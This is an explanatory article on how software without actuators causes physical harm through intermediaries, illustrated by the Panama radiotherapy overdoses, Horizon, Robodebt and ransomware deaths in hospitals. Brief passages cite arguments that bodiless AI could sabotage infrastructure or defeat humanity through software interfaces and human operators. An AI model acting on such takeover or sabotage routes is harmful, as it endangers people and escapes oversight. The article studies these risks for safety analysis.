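# Whether software without actuators can cause physical harm

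## How software with no moving parts reaches the physical world

A running program produces data, such as a number on a screen, a message, an order to buy shares, or a command to another machine. Physical harm requires energy or matter to reach a body or an object, so when a program contributes to harm, something other than the program delivers that energy or matter. Whether the program counts as a cause depends partly on how "cause" is defined and partly on what people have connected the program to. This question arises for hospital dose calculators and emergency-call systems as much as for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which still has no body.

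Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, wrote in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM that software "cannot catch on fire or explode; it is an abstraction." Her point was that a program can be judged safe or unsafe only as part of a whole system, not that software is harmless. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the rocket exploded and destroyed the satellite it carried.

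An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor, a valve or a switch. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more loosely for internet-connected devices, as the part "capable of changing something in the physical world". A software-only system is a program that outputs only data and whose owners gave it no actuators of its own. Chatbots and spreadsheets fit this definition, but a robot vacuum cleaner does not. An intermediary is the person, institution, market or machine that turns such a program's output into a physical event.

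Software with no moving parts can cause physical harm when someone or something acts on its output. In one example from the *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software*, published by the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), a program misreads a rapid test for an infection, the infected user does not stay at home, and the disease spreads. The program itself only displays a wrong result. The MHRA regards this kind of indirect harm as the most probable outcome of a serious incident involving software sold as a medical device.

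Engineers draw the same thing as a loop. A controller compares the state of a process with a goal and sends a signal to an actuator, the actuator changes the process, and sensors send measurements back to the controller. In Leveson's version, a person can fill any of these roles, even the actuator's. A nurse who sets a pump to the rate shown on a screen does what a motor would do in an automatic pump, though it is clearer to call the nurse an intermediary and keep "actuator" for devices. The controller acts on a model of the process, and Leveson writes that unsafe control actions most often happen because this model is wrong, as when a pilot thinks the aircraft is flying normally but it has stalled. A software-only system can cause harm this way, by giving false information to someone at the controls.

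Intermediaries differ in how much judgement they bring. A doctor who relies on a risk score can still doubt it. A service that depends on a program, such as an ambulance dispatch room, has less choice, and the program may cause harm by producing no output at all. The MHRA's examples include patient monitoring that stops and alarms that never sound. A networked machine has no judgement. If a pump accepts commands over the network, a program with no actuators of its own can in effect use the pump's.

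The remaining intermediaries are people with their own motives. In a market, thousands of orders together set a price, which affects who can afford heating. A message can lead its audience to gather in the street. A hired worker follows instructions for payment, whether to make a delivery or break a window, and may not know that a program wrote them.

### Direct and indirect harm

Whether software alone can hurt anyone depends on whether the harm has to be direct. If it does, the answer is no. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, where they write that virtual AI can cause harm, but not "directly in the physical world". Martin and Mercer (2025) come close to it in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which compares AI systems with employees who betray an organisation from within. They observe that most AI systems can have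 physical effects only through something else, such as the control systems of infrastructure. That leaves an AI system less scope than a human insider for sabotage or murder, though Martin and Mercer think robots and drones are closing the gap fast.

The software inside a robot only emits signals, and the motors make the physical contact. If only contact counted as direct harm, that software could never cause any, and no factory safety engineer could work on that basis. "Direct" has to mean something like "with no independent decision between the output and the event", which is a matter of degree. A chatbot's bad advice is less direct than a robot's movement because a reader must first decide to follow it, whereas a robot can run someone over before anybody has a chance to object. A command to a networked valve is nearly direct, even when the program that sent it has no body.

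On the wide reading, harm through an intermediary counts, just as an officer who orders the shelling of a village harms the villagers even though the gunners fire. Legislators and international bodies have tended to adopt this reading for AI. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health or certain other damage, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the same phrase in its definition of an AI incident. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

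The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The harm can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a program analyses a scan wrongly, a physician makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, and the patient suffers. The guidance excludes harm that comes from users' own wrong and unexpected use of the system. It concerns what companies must report and is not yet binding. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists it as a draft and gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the first of the rules for high-risk systems will apply.

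Unlike the officer, who intends the shelling and can stand trial for it, a dose calculator has no intentions. The wide reading is a claim about causes, and it leaves open who is to blame and how large the harm is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer the objection that AI "has no body" by pointing out that a body is one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, organisations and human operators. The argument that an AI without a body could defeat humanity depends on the wide reading. Counting a misread scan as a case of software causing physical harm also depends on it, but does not commit anyone to that argument.

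Even a program with no intermediary (no network, no printer, nobody reading the screen) runs on a physical machine, which draws power and gives off almost all of it as heat. Occasionally that heat is enough to hurt someone. The MHRA's examples of reportable incidents include a watch that burns the wearer's skin while running a monitoring app. Martin and Mercer, writing in early 2025, put the power used by large language models and their data centres at around two per cent of the world's electricity generation. These effects come from computing itself and don't depend on the content of the output. Programs this isolated are rare, since hardly anyone pays to run software whose results nobody will use.

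### Contributing causes and statistical deaths

When a chain of events has several links, one link is rarely the sole cause. Air accident investigators have dealt with this problem for decades. Annex 13, the international standard for their work, separates causes, which led to the accident, from contributing factors, whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, gives both definitions, and neither implies fault. The distinction is not sharp. A 2008 working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, cites a manual that defines causes as events that did the damage "alone, or in combination with others".

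For software, the right notion of cause is usually the looser one, a contributing cause, which makes a harm more likely or worse without being its only cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients arrive at a group of hospitals with the same condition, and that 100 of them would die under ordinary care. A faulty program places them all too far down the queue, and 150 die. If the delay saved nobody, the program contributed to 50 deaths. The files look alike, so an investigator can't tell which 50, and for any one of the dead the odds are two to one that the patient would have died anyway. An investigator who asked of each file whether the patient would probably have lived would answer no 150 times and conclude that the program had caused no deaths. The test in the Commission's draft includes both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", and it would run into this problem if regulators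 applied the stricter phrase, "more probable", case by case.

Those 50 are statistical deaths, which researchers infer from a raised death rate without being able to say which people would otherwise have lived. In a named death, somebody can identify the person and the cause, such as a patient who received ten times the right dose because of a number on a screen.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted the death of a particular person with statistical death. Strangers will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, he observed, but few will weep over a tax decision that lets hospitals decay and a few more patients die. A particular person's death stirs guilt and awe, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death", a line quoted in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, an article on why identified victims attract more help. Statistical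 deaths are just as real, but they require different evidence. Logs and witnesses can establish a named person's death, while establishing statistical deaths requires a comparison group or another good estimate of how many people would have died anyway, and the result has a margin of error.

### Estimating the harm

The OECD treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences are. When an output has to pass through an intermediary, it helps to split the probability into steps:

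**expected harm = number of outputs × chance that someone acts on one × chance that no check stops it × severity**

The numbers in this example are invented. A dose calculator produces 10,000 wrong doses in a year, and doctors prescribe one in five of them, or 2,000. Pharmacists checking the prescriptions miss 5 per cent of the errors, so 100 wrong doses reach patients. If one in 50 of those doses kills, the expected harm is 2 deaths a year.

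The 5 per cent miss rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Suppose the hospital measured it by showing its pharmacists all 10,000 errors, of which they missed 500. Many of the 10,000 are obvious, and the doctors catch those too. The pharmacists normally see only the 2,000 errors that the doctors missed, and a dose that looks right to a doctor will often look right to a pharmacist. If 400 of the 500 misses are among those 2,000, the pharmacists' miss rate on the errors they actually see is 20 per cent, and the expected harm is 8 deaths instead of 2.

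This is why each chance must be conditional on the step before. Write N for the number of outputs, A for "someone acts on the output", U for "no check stops it" and S for severity:

E(harm) = N × P(A) × P(U | A) × E(S | A and U)

The vertical bar means "given that". Severity is also conditional, and it can change the estimate in the opposite direction. People rarely miss a hundredfold overdose, so the errors that both readers miss may be milder than the average error. If only one in 100 of these errors is fatal, the number of deaths falls from 8 to 4.

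Leveson makes a similar complaint about official risk assessments. Most of them, she writes, assume that failures are independent, and virtually every accident she examined involved a system whose assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. According to a later article in Communications of the ACM, software undermines the assumption of independence by coupling the parts of a system in unexpected ways. Leveson would stop using such estimates as a basis for confidence. That seems right when the estimate is the product of four guesses, but the formula still helps readers find which number a claim depends on and whether anyone has measured it. Sienicki and Sienicki call for the same care with longer chains, where evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

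An average also doesn't show whether the harm is spread out or happens all at once. Expected losses add up whether or not the errors are connected, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, but the chance of many severe losses at once depends heavily on the connections. An average of eight deaths a year could mean a few deaths at a time from unrelated errors, or a 1% chance each year that a faulty update reaches every hospital on the same morning and kills 800 people.

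Which factors matter most depends on the intermediary. If a networked valve executes any valid command, a single output can be enough to cause harm, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the checks. A message urging violence might reach ten million readers, and if only one in a million acts on it, that is still ten people.

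## People and institutions acting on wrong computer output

When a professional or a government office acts on a program's output, there is usually time to check it first. Whether that helps depends on what they check. In the best-documented medical case, two physicists signed each patient's chart, but neither tested the one number that was wrong.

### The radiotherapy overdoses in Panama

Between August 2000 and March 2001, 28 cancer patients at Panama's National Oncology Institute received too much radiation, in some cases twice the prescribed dose. The main technical account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), by a team the agency sent at the government's request. The institute treated tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt source. Operators can't adjust the strength of such a source, so the dose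 depends on how long the beam is on, and a planning program calculated that time.

The planning software did not operate the cobalt unit. A statement from the US medical regulator, the FDA, lists them as products of two different companies, and staff at the institute passed the treatment time from one to the other on paper. A physicist copied the time from a printout into the patient's chart, a second physicist checked the copy and signed, and a technician ran the machine for that long.

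To protect healthy tissue, staff placed shielding blocks in the beam. A physicist entered each block into the program by tracing its outline on a digitising tablet. When a doctor wanted a map of the dose as well as a treatment time, the program accepted no more than four blocks, but one of the oncologists wanted five. For a while the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, so patients received a few per cent less than the prescribed dose. In August 2000 they found that the program would accept all the blocks as a single shape if they traced a loop along the inner edges and then another along the outer edges.

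If the two loops ran in opposite directions, the program calculated about the right treatment time. If both ran clockwise, it calculated that only half the true dose would reach a point ten centimetres inside the body, and it doubled the treatment time to compensate. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reproduces a plan in which the time per session rose from 0.50 to 1.01 minutes. Cari Borrás was the lead medical physicist for the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also investigated. No warning appeared on the screen, and the printed diagram showed every block in its proper place. According to the manual, it made no difference whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, but that statement was written for a single outline, not for two loops.

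In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and they asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because their review, like the routine double check, assumed that the computer's treatment times were correct. More patients fell ill in December. Auditors tested the planning program in February 2001, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks. They used the old way, with one block in the beam, and measured a dose within 2.1 per cent of the prediction. The physicists found the error in March.

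By the end of May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died. The IAEA team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths and that cancer had caused one, and it had too little information about the other two. Radiation damage to the bowel can take months or years to kill, and by August 2005, according to Borrás, 23 of the patients had died, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. All 28 already had cancer, which makes any single death harder to attribute, but the doses were high enough to explain the injuries, and almost all exceeded levels already known to cause such complications.

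A manual calculation of the treatment time would have caught the error before the first patient was treated, as would measuring the dose in a tank of water. The calculation needs only the strength of the source, the size of the field, the depth of the tumour and a few published tables. PAHO's physicists did it for the first patient who had died, using a copy of the chart, and got 94 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) where the doctor had prescribed 40.

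The overdosed patients also spent about twice as long in the beam as other patients with similar tumours, which was a simpler sign of the error. The technicians apparently did not notice, and the IAEA team linked this to the workload of 70 to 80 patients a day, many of them treated in the evening with only a technician present. The two signatures on each chart gave no protection against this error, because they confirmed only that the wrong number had been copied correctly.

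### How false figures became debts and criminal charges

A hospital has reason to find out if its patients are getting the wrong dose, but an institution that is owed money has less reason to doubt the program that calculates the debt.

In about September 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that each branch should hold. When a software error made this total too high, an honest count came out short, and the system displayed a loss although no money was missing. The Post Office then demanded the money from the postmaster, who was liable for losses under the contract. It also brought prosecutions in England and Wales until 2013, using the figures to prove that money had gone and arguing that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. English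 courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a postmaster had little chance of getting such evidence from the Post Office's system.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, found in the first volume of its report (2025) that many hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted and many thousands wrongly held responsible for losses that never happened. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that more than 1,000 people were prosecuted and more than 10,000 were seeking redress.

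Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived. Some Fujitsu employees had known even before the launch that it could produce false losses, and Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this too. The Post Office continued to maintain that the data were always accurate. A postmaster who disputed a shortfall was therefore asking a creditor to give up its own evidence, which would have cast doubt on every earlier case. The dispute shifted in the postmasters' favour only when about 555 claimants sued together and a High Court judge accepted their main arguments.

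In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams listed lost homes and businesses, bankruptcies, wrecked marriages, imprisonment and reports of illness. He also spoke of people who, "it is said", were driven to suicide. The careful wording reflects how these deaths were counted. According to the website Post Office Scandal, Williams asked the Post Office how many people appeared to have killed themselves because of a false shortfall. The Post Office named six former postmasters and seven other workers, based on compensation claims and press monitoring. The inquiry also received evidence, also reported in the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*, that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that ten of them had attempted it.

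The count of thirteen suicides includes only reported cases and could be too low, since some families never made a claim. Nobody has compared it with the number of suicides expected among so many people over 25 years. The people who died are identified, unlike in a statistical estimate of deaths, but it is uncertain how much the false debt contributed to each death. It is hard to believe that it contributed nothing when somebody was facing prison over money that was never missing.

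Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which took a person's income over a longer period and spread it evenly. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a false debt without any software bug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully declared no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the average makes those declarations look false, so the person seems to owe money.

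Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives a count of 526,000 and reports that the scheme, which was supposed to save money, cost the government A$565.2 million. To disprove a debt, a person might need payslips from a job that had ended years before.

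Some people challenged their debts and won, but each decision settled one person's debt and left income averaging in place for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued while Australia's administrative tribunal rejected the method in numerous decisions and oversight agencies held several inquiries.

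The department treated deaths in the same way. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident that there had been others. The fault lay in the scheme's rule, but a death might lead officials to review only that person's file. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the deaths did not lead either of the responsible departments to review the scheme.

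### Why people follow a wrong output

Sometimes the person who receives a wrong figure has nothing to compare it with. In early 2000 a hospital laboratory in Sheffield was using a program to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from her age. Because of the year-2000 bug, the program got the ages wrong. More than 150 women received wrong results before staff found the error in May. At least four women whom the program had placed in the low-risk group were carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. Women in that group were not normally offered a diagnostic test, so these four lost the chance to find out and decide for themselves what to do. A midwife could not have spotted the error from one plausible risk figure, only by looking at many results together.

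Drivers who follow navigation software can check its directions against the road they see. In August 2009 a woman and her six-year-old son became stranded in Death Valley, California, after following a satellite navigation device along a remote track, and the boy died before rangers found them. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) took its title from the name rangers there already used for such cases, and examined 158 serious incidents reported in the news. A common problem was missing or wrong information about road features, such as unpaved surfaces or low bridges. News reports over-represent dramatic events, and the study did not count uneventful journeys, so it cannot establish how dangerous navigation software is, or whether drivers with paper maps got lost less often. It does show that some people keep following directions even when they can see that the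 road doesn't match them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

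Students in a simulator have little at stake and no expertise to fall back on, but wrong output can also mislead professionals trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. It also had no group working without AI, so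 it cannot show whether doctors would do better with no advice at all.

Automation bias partly explains what happened in Panama, where staff kept assuming that the computer was right even though patients were sick and treatment times were unusually long. It explains Horizon poorly, because people kept telling courts that the system was reliable when they knew it could show losses that had not occurred.

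### Whether the people were the real cause

One could object that people caused the harm in all these cases and the software only provided the circumstances. The physicists took a shortcut they had not tested, the Post Office prosecuted, and ministers chose to average incomes. A more careful person in the same position would have prevented the harm.

The Panama overdoses are an unusually good test of this objection because the program's behaviour varied while the staff's conduct stayed much the same. Borrás identified 56 patients whose blocks the physicists had entered as a single shape with two loops. Nobody had written the procedure down, and by chance the loops ran in the same direction for half of the patients and in opposite directions for the other half. For all 56, the same physicists took the same shortcut and skipped the same check. The average overdose was 6 per cent when the loops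 ran in opposite directions and 65 per cent when they ran in the same direction. The way the program handled the second loop can explain this difference, but carelessness cannot, since the staff were equally careless with both groups.

The staff's shortcut, the lack of a manual check and the flaw in the software all contributed to the accident. Even with the flaw, nobody would have received a double dose if the staff had avoided the shortcut or done a manual check. The IAEA team also attributed the accident to a combination of human and technical factors, but declined to say who was legally responsible.

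AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees* reports that the ministry dismissed two physicists and one doctor, suspended four more doctors, barred a third physicist from related work for three years and reprimanded four technicians. In 2004 a court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison and acquitted the third. Prosecutors charged neither the hospital nor the oncologists. Before the trial, eWeek reported that the physicists might be held responsible for "introducing changes into the software", although they had changed only the way they entered data. The software company, Multidata, sided with the prosecution, and its general business manager told Baseline that the physicists had been negligent. The company's manual did tell users to verify results independently.

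According to Borrás, US regulators found that Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving certain types of block, had not found the root cause, and was still selling a version that could make the same mistake. *FDA to radiologists* (Dworetzky, 2016) describes a 2003 court decree that halted the firm's work on medical devices. Two physicists therefore received prison sentences in one country while regulators in another established that the manufacturer was responsible for fixing the flaw, and both findings can be correct. But the sentences look harsh compared with the treatment of the hospital managers, who had no procedure for testing the program's output and had set no rule that the physicists could have broken.

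The Horizon and Robodebt inquiries placed most of the responsibility on managers, officials and ministers. Williams wrote of "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at the Post Office and Fujitsu and by both institutions. Catherine Holmes, who headed the Robodebt commission, called the scheme "a costly failure of public administration", in a passage Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister Bill Shorten read out another passage, about a former minister who defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

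These judgements about who should have behaved differently seem right, but they do not explain the scale of the harm. A clerk who misunderstands how income works makes mistakes in one pile of files, and a colleague with another pile may notice. When the same mistake is built into a program, it affects every file, and no colleague is doing the work differently. The IAEA team therefore recommended that hospitals verify the computer's treatment times by hand and that manufacturers make their programs display a warning when a user departs from the instructions. In Panama, the manual check would have been enough on its own, and a clear warning might well have been too.

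## Deaths when digital services stop working

When software stops working, the staff who relied on it must either manage without it or stop. They have no output to check, whereas a pharmacist shown a wrong dose can check it against a table. Criminals have put many hospitals in this position with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data or systems until the owner pays. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* counts 163 victims among 4,531 US general hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Van Alstin (2026), in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, reports that some later attacks are missing from the federal government's records. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's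 *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

### How an outage reaches a patient

Hospital staff who lose their computers go back to paper. They can still write notes, but paper can't replace stored scans, automatic allergy warnings, or alarms that sound when a patient's heartbeat changes. The laboratory may still be able to test blood, but somebody has to carry the results to the ward.

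*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with accounts that patients and staff posted on Reddit. Oncologists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Spinal surgeons who could not open a patient's scans risked operating at the wrong level of the spine. One clinician wrote that results for troponin, a protein that helps diagnose heart attacks, were arriving four hours late. Others described patients dying while staff tried to reach a colleague without working pagers or telephones. Nobody has verified the Reddit posts, and the review counts kinds of harm, so it shows how an outage can hurt people but not how often.

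An outage can also harm patients who never enter the hospital. A hospital that cannot read scans or process blood tests will often ask ambulance crews to go elsewhere, which lengthens the journey for someone having a stroke. Straw and colleagues cite research finding that the distance and travel time to the nearest unaffected hospital were four to seven times as great for rural hospitals hit by ransomware as for urban ones.

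It was still not obvious that deaths would rise, because some hospital treatment does patients no good. One study found that heart patients received less intensive treatment while senior cardiologists were away at national meetings, and were no more likely to die. But another found that deaths rose when hospital nurses went on strike. To find out whether ransomware attacks increased deaths, researchers needed to count the deaths and make a good estimate of how many there would have been without the attacks.

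### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The best estimate comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which treats the attacks as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that can be used to estimate cause and effect. The researchers built a database of attacks on US health providers from a security company's records, the government's list of data breaches and news coverage. An earlier working paper with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gives the details. Between 2016 and 2021, 74 of these attacks hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the hospital attacks to claims under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

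The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper found that 26 per cent fewer patients arrived by ambulance and that outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44 per cent. The number of clinicians at work did not change, but they could do less.

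The main estimate covers only patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Comparing death rates for all patients before and during an attack would be misleading, because ambulances take some of the sickest elsewhere and the hospital may postpone others. Its death rate could fall just because it turned away people with heart attacks. Neither the patients already there nor their doctors could have known the attack was coming, and Neprash and colleagues found nothing about a hospital in the preceding week, including its death rate, that predicted when it would be attacked.

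This solution creates another problem, because people in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have recently come and gone. Sicker patients stay longer, so they are more likely to be there on that day. The researchers accounted for this by measuring the same gap at hospitals that were working normally. The main comparison group was similar hospitals in the same state, which followed the same state rules, but outside the attacked hospital's referral region, the area within which patients usually travel for specialist care. Neighboring hospitals would have been a poor comparison because they were taking in the diverted patients. A second group was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

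At the comparison hospitals, patients in hospital on the day of the attack had a death rate 2.8 percentage points higher than patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had already left. This gap was 1.2 points wider at the attacked hospitals, or 1.27 points wider after adjustment for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

In the main comparison, the estimated increase is 1.27 deaths per 100 patients, from a baseline of 3.74 to about 5, or 34 per cent. With the future victims as the comparison group, it is 1.40 deaths per 100 patients on a baseline of 3.64, or 38 per cent.

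The percentages may sound worse than they should because the baseline is an average over all the patients in the comparison, most of whom had already gone home, while the estimate concerns the sicker patients still in hospital. The unadjusted gap of 2.8 points suggests that about 6 per cent of these sicker patients would have died anyway. Relative to that figure, 1.27 points is an increase of about a fifth, though the number of extra deaths is the same.

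Straw and colleagues give the published paper's total as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month. Both ends of that range imply that some 5,400 of these patients were in attacked hospitals when the attacks began. An earlier version of the research put the total at 42 to 67 (SecureWorld, 2024). The range of 69 to 76 reflects only the choice of comparison group. The statistical margin of error is much wider, since the main estimate's standard error of 0.44 percentage points would allow a total from about 20 deaths to about 115.

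In the working paper, deaths rose more in the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people. When the published analysis excluded the two largest attacks, the increase was 1.15 points, close to the main figure, though with fewer patients the margin of error just reached zero. The choice of comparison hospitals mattered more. The working paper used a broader group and found an increase of only 0.77 points, not quite statistically significant.

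The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Perhaps some of the patients who died in hospital would have died within weeks anyway, or would have left for a hospice if the outage had not delayed them. A rise of one point is also harder to detect against the larger number of deaths over a month. The rise in hospital deaths is therefore much better supported than any claim about how many years of life the patients lost.

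On the other hand, the true number of deaths could easily be higher, because the total covers only patients whose bills Medicare pays directly. That excludes most people under 65 and everyone in Medicare's privately run plans. The total also leaves out patients who arrived after the attack began and those whose ambulance went elsewhere.

A short outage may do much less damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through the UK's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 per cent fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals. It found no difference in mortality, but the attack was over in less than 24 hours and most systems came back fairly quickly. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher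 mortality index for 2017 as a whole. A few days of disruption could hardly change a full-year figure much, so it seems more likely that hospitals with neglected computers also had other problems.

### Patients sent to other hospitals

On 1 May 2021 ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego County that together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent compared with the four weeks before. The median wait for a treatment area rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47.

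Stroke patients still got their brain scans as fast as before, in a median of 18 minutes compared with 19. The departments evidently protected their most urgent cases, and other patients had the longer waits. Daily visits rose from 218 before the attack to 251 during it and were still at 239 in the four weeks afterward, so some of the increase probably had another cause. Dameff and colleagues had no comparison hospitals with which to check this.

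In *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, Abouk and Powell (2024) studied disruptive attacks on hospitals across California from 2014 to 2020. *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* reports that emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose for up to four weeks, by as much as 7.1 per cent in the third week, while inpatient admissions there did not change significantly. The rise in emergency visits was much smaller than in San Diego, where one attack disabled four large hospitals at once.

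Whether the crowding killed anyone is less clear. Neprash and colleagues found that the death rate among patients already in neighbouring hospitals in the same referral region when an attack began was 0.13 points higher, well within the margin of error. The working paper found no rise among patients those hospitals admitted in the first week. By contrast, Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

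The two findings are compatible. A few extra minutes in an ambulance or a crowded emergency department can decide whether somebody in cardiac arrest lives, while a patient who already has a bed and a nurse may be unaffected. Many people in cardiac arrest also die before being admitted, so a count of admitted patients would miss them. But one survivor among 22 patients would give a survival rate of 4.5 per cent, and with numbers that small, a few unlucky cases could account for much of the fall.

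Care can also slow down after the computers are working again. Researchers at Vanderbilt University compared more than 3,000 US hospitals, about a tenth of which had reported a data breach. Breaches include lost laptops and staff looking at records without permission, so in many of these cases no system had stopped. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that after a breach, patients with a suspected heart attack waited an extra 2.7 minutes for an electrocardiogram, a test used to diagnose heart attacks, and that there were as many as 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks a year.

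The researchers linked this to the measures that hospitals took to repair their security. An extra login at every terminal could plausibly delay care by a couple of minutes, but the study did not observe that delay killing particular patients, and hospitals that suffer breaches may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. If the link is causal, hospitals have to weigh slower care against the benefits of better security. Thirty-six per 10,000 is 0.36 percentage points, less than a third of the increase during a ransomware attack, but the slower care can last much longer.

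### The deaths that investigators could name

In early June 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted blood testing at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital's trust carried out its standard investigation and identified several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result", according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025).

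The trust made this public only in June 2025, about a year after the attack. In November 2024, local NHS managers had counted five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. By January 2025, NHS data showed two severe cases. The BBC's report gives a later count of nearly 600 incidents, of which 170 harmed patients, one of them severely. These counts may have used different definitions and covered different areas, but no deaths were on record in the first six months.

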